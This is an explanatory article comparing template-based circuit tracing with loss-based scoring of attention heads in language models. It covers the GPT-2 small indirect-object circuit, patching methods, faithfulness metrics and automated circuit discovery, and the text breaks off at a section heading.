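# Studying attention heads with next-token prediction or with prompt templates: what each method can show

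## What are the two approaches, and what does each need before it can start?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT, Llama and most other current language models. It carries information from one place in a text to another. Heads acquire their roles during training rather than by design, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one does. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow.

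Researchers mostly study heads in one of two ways. Some pick a narrow behaviour, write many prompts with the same structure, and trace by hand which heads produce the answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to study how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, picks the name that ends a sentence. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop together and then "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Others take a collection of prompts with their continuations and score every head by its effect on how well the model predicts the continuations. The main example is causal head gating, which Nam, Conklin and colleagues applied to Llama 3 models in *Causal Head Gating* (2025).

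Nam and colleagues present their method as needing neither hypotheses nor prompt templates. That is broadly right, but this description combines several decisions that a researcher can make separately, and distinguishing them requires some background.

### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of the steps in between. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which consists of several heads side by side, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position on its own. Both parts add their output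 to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that every layer reads from and writes to. A head reads the stream at some tokens, mixes the contents according to its attention weights, and adds the result to the stream at another token. In the sentence about the drink, a head at the word "to" can attend to "Mary" and write something that raises the logit of "Mary". GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in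 all. Researchers refer to each head by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10.

Each head's output is one term in a sum, so a researcher can remove that term, run the rest of the model and see how the prediction changes. This is called ablation. The simplest version replaces the head's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output as a constant, so they replaced the output with its average over a set of reference prompts instead. Averaging keeps what is the same across those prompts and removes what varies. If a head always outputs some name, its average still represents a name, but no particular one.

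A researcher can also replace a head's output with the output the same head produced on a different prompt. This is activation patching, which the head-gating literature calls causal mediation analysis. It takes one run on the prompt that supplies the output and two on the prompt that receives it, first without the swap and then with it. The head's effect is the difference between the two runs on the receiving prompt.

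A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. A list of the heads in a circuit doesn't show the mechanism, meaning the computation the heads perform together.

### Two measures that can disagree

An ablation changes the model's output, and somebody has to decide how to put a number on the change. Scoring methods like causal head gating use next-token loss, the quantity that language models minimise in training. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

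next-token loss = −ln p(Mary)

The loss of a longer continuation is the sum of its tokens' losses. A token's loss is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, and it rises by 0.69 each time that probability is halved.

Template studies mostly use the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of one chosen wrong answer. Softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total, and in a difference between two tokens that total cancels. The logit difference therefore equals the log-odds between the two names, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a study of patching on the same task, points out:

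logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln [p(Mary) / p(John)]

Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6 and "John" 0.1, and ablating a head lowers these to 0.3 and 0.05. The loss on "Mary" rises from 0.51 to 1.20, so the head has a large effect by that measure. But it has no effect on the logit difference, which stays at 1.79 because "Mary" is still six times as likely as "John".

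Both readings are correct. The head in this example makes names more likely in general but doesn't help choose between them. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) discuss a head that raises the logits of all names in this way, and argue that it should not count as part of the circuit for picking the recipient. They consider it an advantage of the logit difference that it cancels such heads out. However, someone who wants to know which heads help the model predict this sentence has reason to include the head.

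The logit difference can also change while the loss stays the same. If an ablation leaves the probability of "Mary" at 0.6 but raises that of "John" from 0.1 to 0.3 by lowering the probabilities of other words, the logit difference drops from 1.79 to 0.69.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John type. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Yet the right name's mean probability was only 49%, so roughly half of the probability went to words other than the two names. A head could therefore change the loss a lot by shifting probability between the names and other words, without changing the logit difference.

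Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe weaknesses in both log-probability and logit difference. The log-probability of the right answer, which is the loss with its sign reversed, barely moves once the model is nearly certain, even if its confidence keeps growing. It also doesn't distinguish heads that promote the right answer from heads that demote the alternatives. The logit difference can improve just because the wrong answer's logit falls. If the model favours the wrong name on a prompt, any damage that flattens the prediction lowers that name's logit most and can look like an improvement. They recommend computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities because they reveal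 different effects. Logits show when a component pushes an answer down, which can disappear once softmax turns low scores into probabilities near zero. Probabilities help to separate changes specific to the answer tokens from changes across the whole vocabulary.

### What a template study starts from

The researcher needs a behaviour that the model already shows reliably, since there is no circuit to find for something it cannot do. They also need a prompt template, which is a sentence with slots to fill. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates and filled the slots with random names, places and objects. Every name had to be a single token so that one next-token prediction would cover the whole answer. The team also needed two answers to compare, in this case the recipient's name and the giver's.

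Finally, the template approach needs a set of counterfactual prompts, which differ from the originals in one controlled way. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob … Carol", so that the grammar stayed the same but no single name was the obvious recipient.

Choosing the two prompts takes the most care, because patching only detects parts of the model that behave differently on them. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it will miss any part that works out that the answer should be a country, since that part does the same thing on both prompts. Zhang and Nanda saw this effect on the Mary-and-John task. When they changed the second mention of the giver, patching missed most of the three heads that copy the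 recipient's name into the answer. When they instead changed the first mention of the giver and the recipient, almost every variant of patching found all three.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, treat this sensitivity to the choice of contrast prompt as an argument against patching altogether. In their example, the model completes "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier work had used prompts with a start year ending in 01 as the contrast. By Ferrando and Voita's own measure of importance, the same heads were active on those prompts too, which makes sense, because the model still has to compare numbers to avoid answering 00. When the start year ended in 00, the comparison heads became less important. They conclude that patching results are subjective. A milder conclusion seems better supported, which is that the contrast helps define what the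 experiment tests, so a badly chosen one tests the wrong thing. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying several contrasts.

### What a loss-based study starts from

Causal head gating needs a dataset of prompts, each with a target text. It keeps the model's weights fixed, multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts these numbers to lower the loss on the target texts. It does not need paired prompts or chosen wrong answers, and the target can be many tokens long, such as a worked solution to a mathematics problem.

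Nam and colleagues motivate this with two problems from a mathematics benchmark that no single template could fit. One is about an infinite sum of cosines and the other about the complex roots of a quadratic equation. They also describe the method as free of target labels, in the sense that it needs no annotation of what the model's internal states represent. But it still needs target text, which for a question-answering dataset contains the correct answer.

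Such a method is "task-agnostic" only in its objective. It uses the same formula for every dataset, but its results vary because the choice of dataset fixes the task. When Nam and colleagues ran the same procedure on different data, roughly half of the heads came out as helpful on mathematics and roughly a quarter on syntax questions. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, make the general point that tasks in this field have no formal specification and are defined only by the datasets used to represent them.

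A task defined in this way usually involves more than its name suggests. To predict a worked solution with low loss, a model has to understand English, reason mathematically, lay out steps and produce LaTeX, the typesetting code for formulas. Even with a dataset of antonyms, where ten example pairs come before each question, the model has to infer from the examples that antonyms are wanted and then produce one. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the basic method cannot distinguish the heads for inferring the task from the heads for producing the antonym.

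### Four separate choices

The two approaches usually differ in four respects at once.

| Choice | Template study | Loss-based scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Prompts from a template, with counterfactual versions | Varied prompts with target text |
| Measure | Logit difference between two answers | Next-token loss on the target text |
| Intervention | Replace a head's output with its value on another prompt, or with an average | Multiply a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 |
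| Hypothesis about the mechanism | Often, though not always at the start | None |

The entries in a column don't have to go together, and when two studies disagree about a head, any of the four may be the reason. Zhang and Nanda changed only the measure, keeping the same prompts and patching. They detected both heads that push against the correct name when they used the logit difference, but missed one when they used plain probability, because the correct name had a probability of just 0.03 on the counterfactual prompts and could barely fall further. (Log-probability has no such lower limit.) They also tried the KL divergence, a measure between the two in the table, which compares the model's entire output distribution with the original one.

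The data can also vary independently. Nam and colleagues combined a template with next-token loss by running causal head gating on six simple word tasks, such as antonyms and capital cities, in a fixed question-and-answer format. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) instead tested a hypothesis from template work on ordinary text. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, a "previous-token head" on the Mary-and-John task. On 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

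The choice of intervention affects what a measure can show. Scaling a head to zero removes everything it contributes, including a general push towards names. Patching from another sentence that also calls for a name leaves that push in place, so the head shows no effect, and Zhang and Nanda note that this holds for any measure. A researcher who used next-token loss in a patching study would therefore still not get the results of causal head gating. Ferrando and Voita use no interventions. They work backwards from a prediction and keep the connections that contributed most to each sum in the residual stream. Their method needs only one run of the model and works on any text, but because it removes nothing, it does not directly show what the model would do without a given head.

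A template study needs a hypothesis about the behaviour, but it can start without one about the mechanism. A researcher can patch every head in turn without knowing which will matter, and Heimersheim and Nanda treat such exploratory sweeps as the normal way to begin, with tests of a specific circuit coming later. Nam and colleagues therefore overstate the requirement when they describe causal mediation analysis as dependent on clear ideas about the mechanism. The contrastive version of their own method also needs a hypothesis. It takes two forms of the same task, one with examples and one with a written instruction, and looks for multipliers that preserve performance on one form and destroy it on the other. This requires a guess about how the task divides, though not about how any head works.

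Rai and colleagues use "hypothesis-driven" differently, for any workflow that assumes a single mechanism behind all the examples in a dataset. By that standard, causal head gating also looks hypothesis-driven, since each fit produces one set of multipliers for the whole dataset. To avoid this assumption, Rai and colleagues first group the examples by which connections in the model matter for each, then look for a circuit in every group. They still use counterfactual prompts and the logit difference, as the template studies do.

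## How is a circuit traced by hand with prompt templates?

The standard example is still the study of GPT-2 small by Wang and colleagues. They introduced path patching and used it to trace backwards from the model's answer to the heads that produce it. They found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads and sorted those 26 into seven classes. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, describes the task they studied as the most replicated in the field and compares the output of six automated algorithms with the original head classes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the circuit as a test case because earlier work had already established what its heads do.

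### The prompts

Wang and colleagues call the Mary-and-John task indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the person who receives something. A typical template is "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", where the final [A] is the word to predict. The team drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from 20 common words. The names in this template follow the order BABA, and each template also has an ABBA version, in which the first two names are swapped. If every prompt used the same order, a model could get every answer right by always copying the first of the two names, or always the second. The counterfactual prompts use three different names, in the order ABC.

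| Order | Prompt | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| BABA | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| ABC | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | No single obvious name |

A simple rule solves the first two: list the names so far, cross out the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit does roughly this.

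The baseline for every experiment is the model's mean logit difference of 3.56. If the difference drops when a researcher patches part of the model with activations from an ABC prompt, that part carried information about which name to choose.

Because the template is fixed and every name, place and object is a single token, a sentence and its ABC version have the same length, and the word at each position has the same grammatical role in both. A researcher can therefore replace a head's output at just one position, such as the second mention of the giver. Two arbitrary sentences from a web page would not have matching positions.

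Aligned positions also let researchers ablate a head with an average that preserves the grammar. Wang and colleagues replace a head's output at each position with its mean at that position over ABC prompts from the same template. Averaging across templates would mix subjects, verbs and conjunctions. The original prompts all repeat a name, so averaging over them would preserve the information that a name is repeated.

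Finally, the two versions differ only in the names, so an effect of patching can't come from the length, topic or wording of the sentence.

This design treats the words that fill the slots as interchangeable, but sometimes they aren't. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts of this type with eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone handed over "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. When they generated the prompts again with other random seeds, the failure rate for keys stayed between 75% and 93%. An average over many fillings can therefore hide large differences between them. The failures don't show that GPT-2 small confuses giver and recipient when keys are involved, because the test was stricter than the logit difference. The model had to produce the right name as its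 next word, so a prompt counted as a failure even if the model still preferred the right name to the wrong one.

### Path patching, step by step

Ordinary activation patching is poorly suited to tracing a chain of heads because it mixes all the routes by which a head can affect the answer. If a researcher replaces the output of a head in layer 5, the change reaches every later layer through the residual stream. Path patching isolates one route, from a single sender head to a chosen set of receivers.

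The receiver is usually the query, key or value input of a later head. The head forms a query at the token it writes to and compares it with a key from each token up to that point. The better a token's key matches the query, the more attention the token gets. Each token also has a value, which is the information the head moves from it. The head adds up these values, weighted by attention, and writes the result into the residual stream.

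Suppose the question is whether head 7.3 influences the queries of certain heads in layer 9. The procedure takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the ABC prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store the same outputs.
3. Run the original prompt again, with the output of head 7.3 set to its ABC value and the outputs of all other heads frozen at their values from step 2. Let the feed-forward layers recompute. Record the queries that the layer 9 heads would now form.
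4. Run the original prompt once more, with those queries set to the recorded values, and compute everything after them normally. Compare the logit difference with that of the unmodified model.

The freezing in step 3 isolates the route. Head 7.3 might also affect layer 9 by changing the output of a head in layer 8, but those heads are frozen and can't pass the change on. The change can still travel through feed-forward layers, so a "direct" effect in this method means one that doesn't pass through another head. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts and repeated the procedure for every possible sender.

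### Which heads write the answer?

The tracing started at the end of the model. Path patching, with the final state of the residual stream as the receiver, measured how much each head directly affects the output. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads push the output towards the right name. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these heads push the output away from the right name.

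Patching shows that a head matters, but further tests are needed to find out what it does. The team first looked at the attention patterns. At the last word of the prompt, the three helpful heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the recipient's name. The team also checked whether the heads promote the names they attend to. Across 500 samples, the more attention a head gave to either name, the more its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

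The second test measured copying separately from attention. Each head has a fixed matrix that converts the information at a token it attends to into the head's output. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first layer, applied this matrix as if the head were attending only to that name, and converted the result into logits. For each of the three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They call these heads name movers because they attend to a name and copy it to the output.

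Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names in the same way but lower the logits of those names. They scored 98% on the copying test when the sign of the matrix was reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they reduce the model's risk of making confident mistakes. Later researchers describe 10.7 as a copy-suppression head.

Combining tests matters because an attention pattern alone can mislead. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined the same task in three models with about a billion parameters. In one of them, ablating the heads with a name-mover attention pattern improved performance by 7 percentage points, while ablating the previous-token heads lowered it by 82 points. Someone who looked only at attention would have named the wrong heads as the main cause. However, ablating the heads with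 the name-mover pattern together with another group of late heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, so the model seems to have a second route to the answer that ablating one group at a time misses.

### Why do the name movers pick the right name?

Working backward, Wang and colleagues next asked what makes the name movers attend to the recipient and not the giver. They were left with the queries at the last word, because they could rule out the other two inputs, the values and the keys, as the main explanation. The values only determine what a name mover copies. The keys at the recipient's name come from early in the sentence, before the giver's name is repeated, so they are unlikely to contain much information about the answer.

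Path patching into these queries pointed to heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the team patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first mention of the giver and less to the recipient. The team therefore named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject (the giver). Such heads are easy to miss with methods that score components one at a time. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that a common automated method gave them low individual scores and dropped some of them when it had to return a small circuit.

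The S-inhibition heads put about half of their attention on the second mention of the giver. From there, they could be passing on either the giver's name, which would make the name movers avoid that word, or the location of its earlier mention, which would make them avoid that place in the sentence regardless of the word.

Both signals normally point to the same person, but the template lets us separate them. Swapping the first two names turns an ABBA prompt into a BABA prompt, which keeps the giver the same but changes the location of the giver's earlier mention. Replacing all the names with random ones, while keeping their order, preserves the location but removes the name information. Wang and colleagues built six versions of the prompts this way. They took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each version, patched them into the original run, and got the following logit differences.

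| Signal about the giver's name | Location signal unchanged | Location signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Recipient's name instead | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × location + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 if the signal is unchanged and −1 if it is inverted, and the name variable is 0 for a random name. The mean error is 7% of the baseline. Location has more than twice the effect of the name. Inverting both signals makes the model favor the giver almost as strongly as it favored the recipient before.

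This experiment depends on the template more than any other in the study, because it requires sentences that differ in exactly one of the two signals. The team found that lengthening the beginning of the sentence barely changed the result (3.56 before, 3.57 after). The location signal therefore seems more likely to encode the distance between the two mentions of the giver than an absolute position.

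### Where does the location come from?

The S-inhibition heads read from the second mention of the giver, so some earlier head must have written the location of the first mention to that position. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values there found four such heads.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues call duplicate-token heads, attend from the second mention of the giver to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend instead to the token just after the first mention, which is typical of induction heads, a type known from earlier research. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends to the "B" and makes the model more likely to repeat it. To find that "B", the induction head relies on previous-token heads, which record at each token the one before it. Wang and colleagues identified heads 2.2 and 4.11 as the previous-token heads with one more round of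 path patching, into the induction heads' keys.

The team checked these roles outside the template by feeding the model sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy, and heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. So these patterns do not depend on names or on sentences about giving.

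The researchers then tested whether the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the location signal. Patching their outputs from sentences with an altered location lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching from sentences with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. This is good evidence that the heads pass on a location rather than a name. Induction heads usually help predict the next token, but here their output serves as a pointer, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how. They also lacked time to confirm from the weights that the duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens.

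They added three heads with less clear attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) that affect the S-inhibition heads' keys. They also added eight "backup" heads, which take over much of the copying when the name movers are ablated. The complete circuit looks like this:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, just after the first mention of the giver, which name came before |
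| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second mention of the giver to the first and write its location |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend to the token after the first mention and write the same information |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Read this at the second mention and steer the name movers away from the giver |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
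| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

The circuit covers only attention heads, but the task also depends on the feed-forward layers, which keep working normally in all of these experiments. Ablating the first feed-forward layer reverses the model's preference between the names. Ablating any one of the others has little effect, but ablating all of the others together lowers the logit difference to −1.1.

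### Three tests of the whole circuit

Evidence for each head doesn't show that the whole list of heads is right, so Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for testing the list as a whole. Later studies have widely adopted or adapted them. In the formulas below, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F of a set of components is the mean logit difference that remains after ablating everything outside that set. A backslash means "without".

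Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit retains 87% of the behaviour.

A circuit can pass this test and still be incomplete. Imagine a model with two separate circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness therefore asks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after losing the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit's heads:

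|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small

In the imaginary model, removing the circuit that the researcher found would leave C with nothing, while M would still have the other circuit. There are too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. The gap between C and M was small when they removed random sets of heads or an entire class, but when they searched for the most damaging sets by adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the behaviour itself. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

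Minimality asks whether every head is needed. For each head v there should be some set K of other heads such that removing v makes a difference once K is gone:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| should be large

Removing each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, but the amounts varied widely. With the other duplicate-token heads already removed, removing head 0.1 lowered it from 1.90 to 0.60. For the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the best set of other heads the team found to remove first gave a drop from only 0.45 to 0.41. The criterion is also lenient because it ignores the direction of the change. With the other two name movers removed, removing head 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, which still counts as evidence that the circuit needs that head.

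Faithfulness alone establishes little, as a comparison with a simpler circuit shows. Wang and colleagues removed 13 heads, half of the full circuit: the negative and backup name movers and the three less clear heads. The smaller circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, lower than the full circuit's. Removing heads at random or class by class showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, while the full circuit passed both tests. The targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

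The team also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink. The logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so adding a sentence does not by itself cause the errors. This supports the general account of repeated names, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well, which their analysis had not covered.

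### How much does the score depend on the test?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined what the 87% measures by varying the details of the ablation while keeping the circuit and the task the same.

The score depended on whether the test removed whole heads or only connections between them. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating entire heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated only the connections outside the circuit, the score rose substantially. When they also followed the token positions in the original description, the median rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. They find this result concerning because this version of the test best matches the original hypothesis.

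Other changes moved the score as well:

- When they ablated heads using values from a single ABC prompt instead of an average, the score went down.
- Ablating at all token positions, without regard to those in the circuit's description, also lowered it.
- Computing the average from more ABC prompts raised it. (The original study used about seven per template.)
- The circuit scored higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts.

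The order of the arithmetic also changes the score. The original score divides the circuit's mean logit difference by the model's mean logit difference. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher result, because the denominator is close to zero on prompts where the model barely prefers one name over the other. Some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores also varied a lot between more ordinary prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. An account of the mechanism should ideally hold for each sentence, and the 87% average doesn't show that the circuit meets that standard.

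Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. A circuit tested with zeros has to include the components that determine that a name should come next, while a circuit tested with averages over ABC prompts only needs those that select which name. They show the same effect in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew in advance. One of its connections carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. That connection belonged to the correct circuit when they ablated with zeros, but not when they used values from other inputs.

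This criticism is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how the model chooses between two names, and averaging over ABC prompts is a sensible way to test their explanation. But the 87% score can only be interpreted alongside the procedure that produced it, and it can't be compared with another circuit's score under a different ablation. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven well-known studies and found that no two were the same.

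### Formal tests of published circuits

A score of 87% is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) developed statistical tests for circuits and applied them to six circuits, including this one, which failed all three of the strict tests.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to do better on a random prompt. The circuit had the higher logit difference on only 24% of prompts, well below the 40% minimum that the test allows. Differences in procedure may explain why this result seems to conflict with the scores above 100% that Miller and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues ablated connections with values from a single counterfactual prompt and did not distinguish token positions. Both choices tended to lower the score in Miller and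 colleagues' experiments.

In the independence test, the researchers removed the circuit and checked whether the performance of the rest of the model was still statistically related to that of the full model. It was, so some information relevant to the task lies outside the circuit.

Shi and colleagues' minimality test removes one connection at a time and compares the effect with that of removing a random, presumably useless connection that they had added to the circuit. Some of the circuit's original connections mattered no more than the random ones, and the researchers could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with the original minimality result because Wang and colleagues only required each head to matter after some other heads were removed. Shi and colleagues required each connection to matter with the rest of the circuit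 intact, so a connection with a working substitute can fail their test but pass the original one.

Only two circuits passed all three tests, and researchers had deliberately built both into tiny models. Shi and colleagues also ran an easier test, which compares a circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits. The name circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits of up to 90% of the model's size. So it is more than an arbitrary set of components, although its boundaries are inexact.

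They caution against judging a circuit by how much damage its removal does. Knocking out this circuit by substituting values from counterfactual prompts hurt performance more than knocking out the entire model. The effect disappeared when they substituted zeros, so they attribute it to the replacement data.

### Do the head classes hold up?

A more recent paper, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, proposes a way to test the classes without relying on anyone's description of the heads. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers swapped pairs of heads in the circuit and measured the change on 40 prompts. They then calculated how well the published classes group similar heads together, using a silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1. The published classes scored 0.21 and random groupings −0.28, so the classes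 reflect real similarities between heads, although 0.21 is far from a clean separation. The test used 18 heads in six classes, which matches the original circuit without the backup name movers.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looks for the smallest set of heads that is sufficient for the behaviour. In GPT-2 small, three of the four S-inhibition heads together reached the threshold of 0.9 on its sufficiency score, while no single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. This fits the earlier evidence that the S-inhibition heads work as a group. The other 23 heads may still contribute, because a smallest sufficient set leaves out any head that isn't needed to reach the threshold.

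The same study repeated the search in five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, which other researchers had trained using the same recipe but different random seeds. At a stricter threshold of 0.95, the smallest sufficient set contained four of the candidate heads in GPT-2 small and two or three in the other models. The size of this set therefore varies between trained models even when the architecture and task are the same.

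## How much of that work can be automated without giving up the template?

Software can take over the search for a circuit, which is the slowest part of tracing one by hand. But it usually still has to start, as Wang and colleagues did, with prompts from a template, a counterfactual version of each prompt, and a right and a wrong answer to compare.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) breaks the manual work into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that shows it, and a measure. They then decide how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or single neurons. Finally, they run repeated patching experiments to remove everything the behaviour doesn't need. The paper automates only this last step, and researchers still have to explain what the remaining parts do.

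### Removing connections one at a time

Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), treats the model as a network in which every head and feed-forward layer has a connection to every later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections. ACDC starts with all of them and works backwards from the output. For each connection, it does the following:

1. Replace what the connection carries with its value on the counterfactual prompt.
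2. Run the model and measure how far its output distribution is from the full model's, using the KL divergence.
3. If the divergence grew by less than a threshold τ, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise restore it.

If G is the full model, H the circuit so far and H′ the same circuit without the connection, the rule for removing it is:

KL(G ‖ H′) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Each test runs with all earlier removals still in place, so the order of the tests can matter. Conmy and colleagues found that it did on one task.

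"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested ACDC against circuits that people had already traced. On the task of completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17", ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which were in the published circuit. In one reported run on the Mary-and-John task, every head it returned belonged to the circuit of Wang and colleagues. But ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, because removing a head that pushes against the right answer looks like an improvement. With the KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds.

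The best settings also varied from task to task. The KL divergence worked better than the logit difference on the names task and worse on a task about Python documentation. In two tiny models with known algorithms, ACDC did poorly with counterfactual values but recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros. Someone studying a new behaviour has no published circuit to check the settings against.

### Estimating every effect at once

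ACDC runs the model once for every connection it tests, which becomes expensive in large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate from calculus. The gradient of the logit difference shows how quickly it changes when the value on a connection changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the full size of the change gives an estimate of what patching would do:

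estimated effect = (counterfactual value − original value) × gradient

Suppose a connection carries two numbers, 2.0 and 1.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 and 1.2 on the counterfactual. If the gradients are 0.4 and −0.5, the estimate is (−1.5 × 0.4) + (0.2 × −0.5) = −0.7, so patching this connection should lower the logit difference by about 0.7. The method, edge attribution patching (EAP), averages these scores over many prompt pairs and keeps the connections with the largest scores in absolute value.

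EAP's estimates can be poor. On the Python task, Syed and colleagues found a weak relationship between the estimates and the results of real patching, with an R² of 0.27. Even so, EAP matched the hand-traced circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. The researchers recommend using EAP to discard most connections and ACDC to refine what is left.

EAP also depends more on the choice of answers than ACDC does. ACDC can use the KL divergence from the full model, which needs no chosen wrong answer. EAP can't usefully do so because it takes its gradient in the unmodified model, where that divergence is zero. Zero is the minimum, so the gradient is also zero, and every connection would score zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific measures, such as the logit difference.

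### When the gradient is misleading

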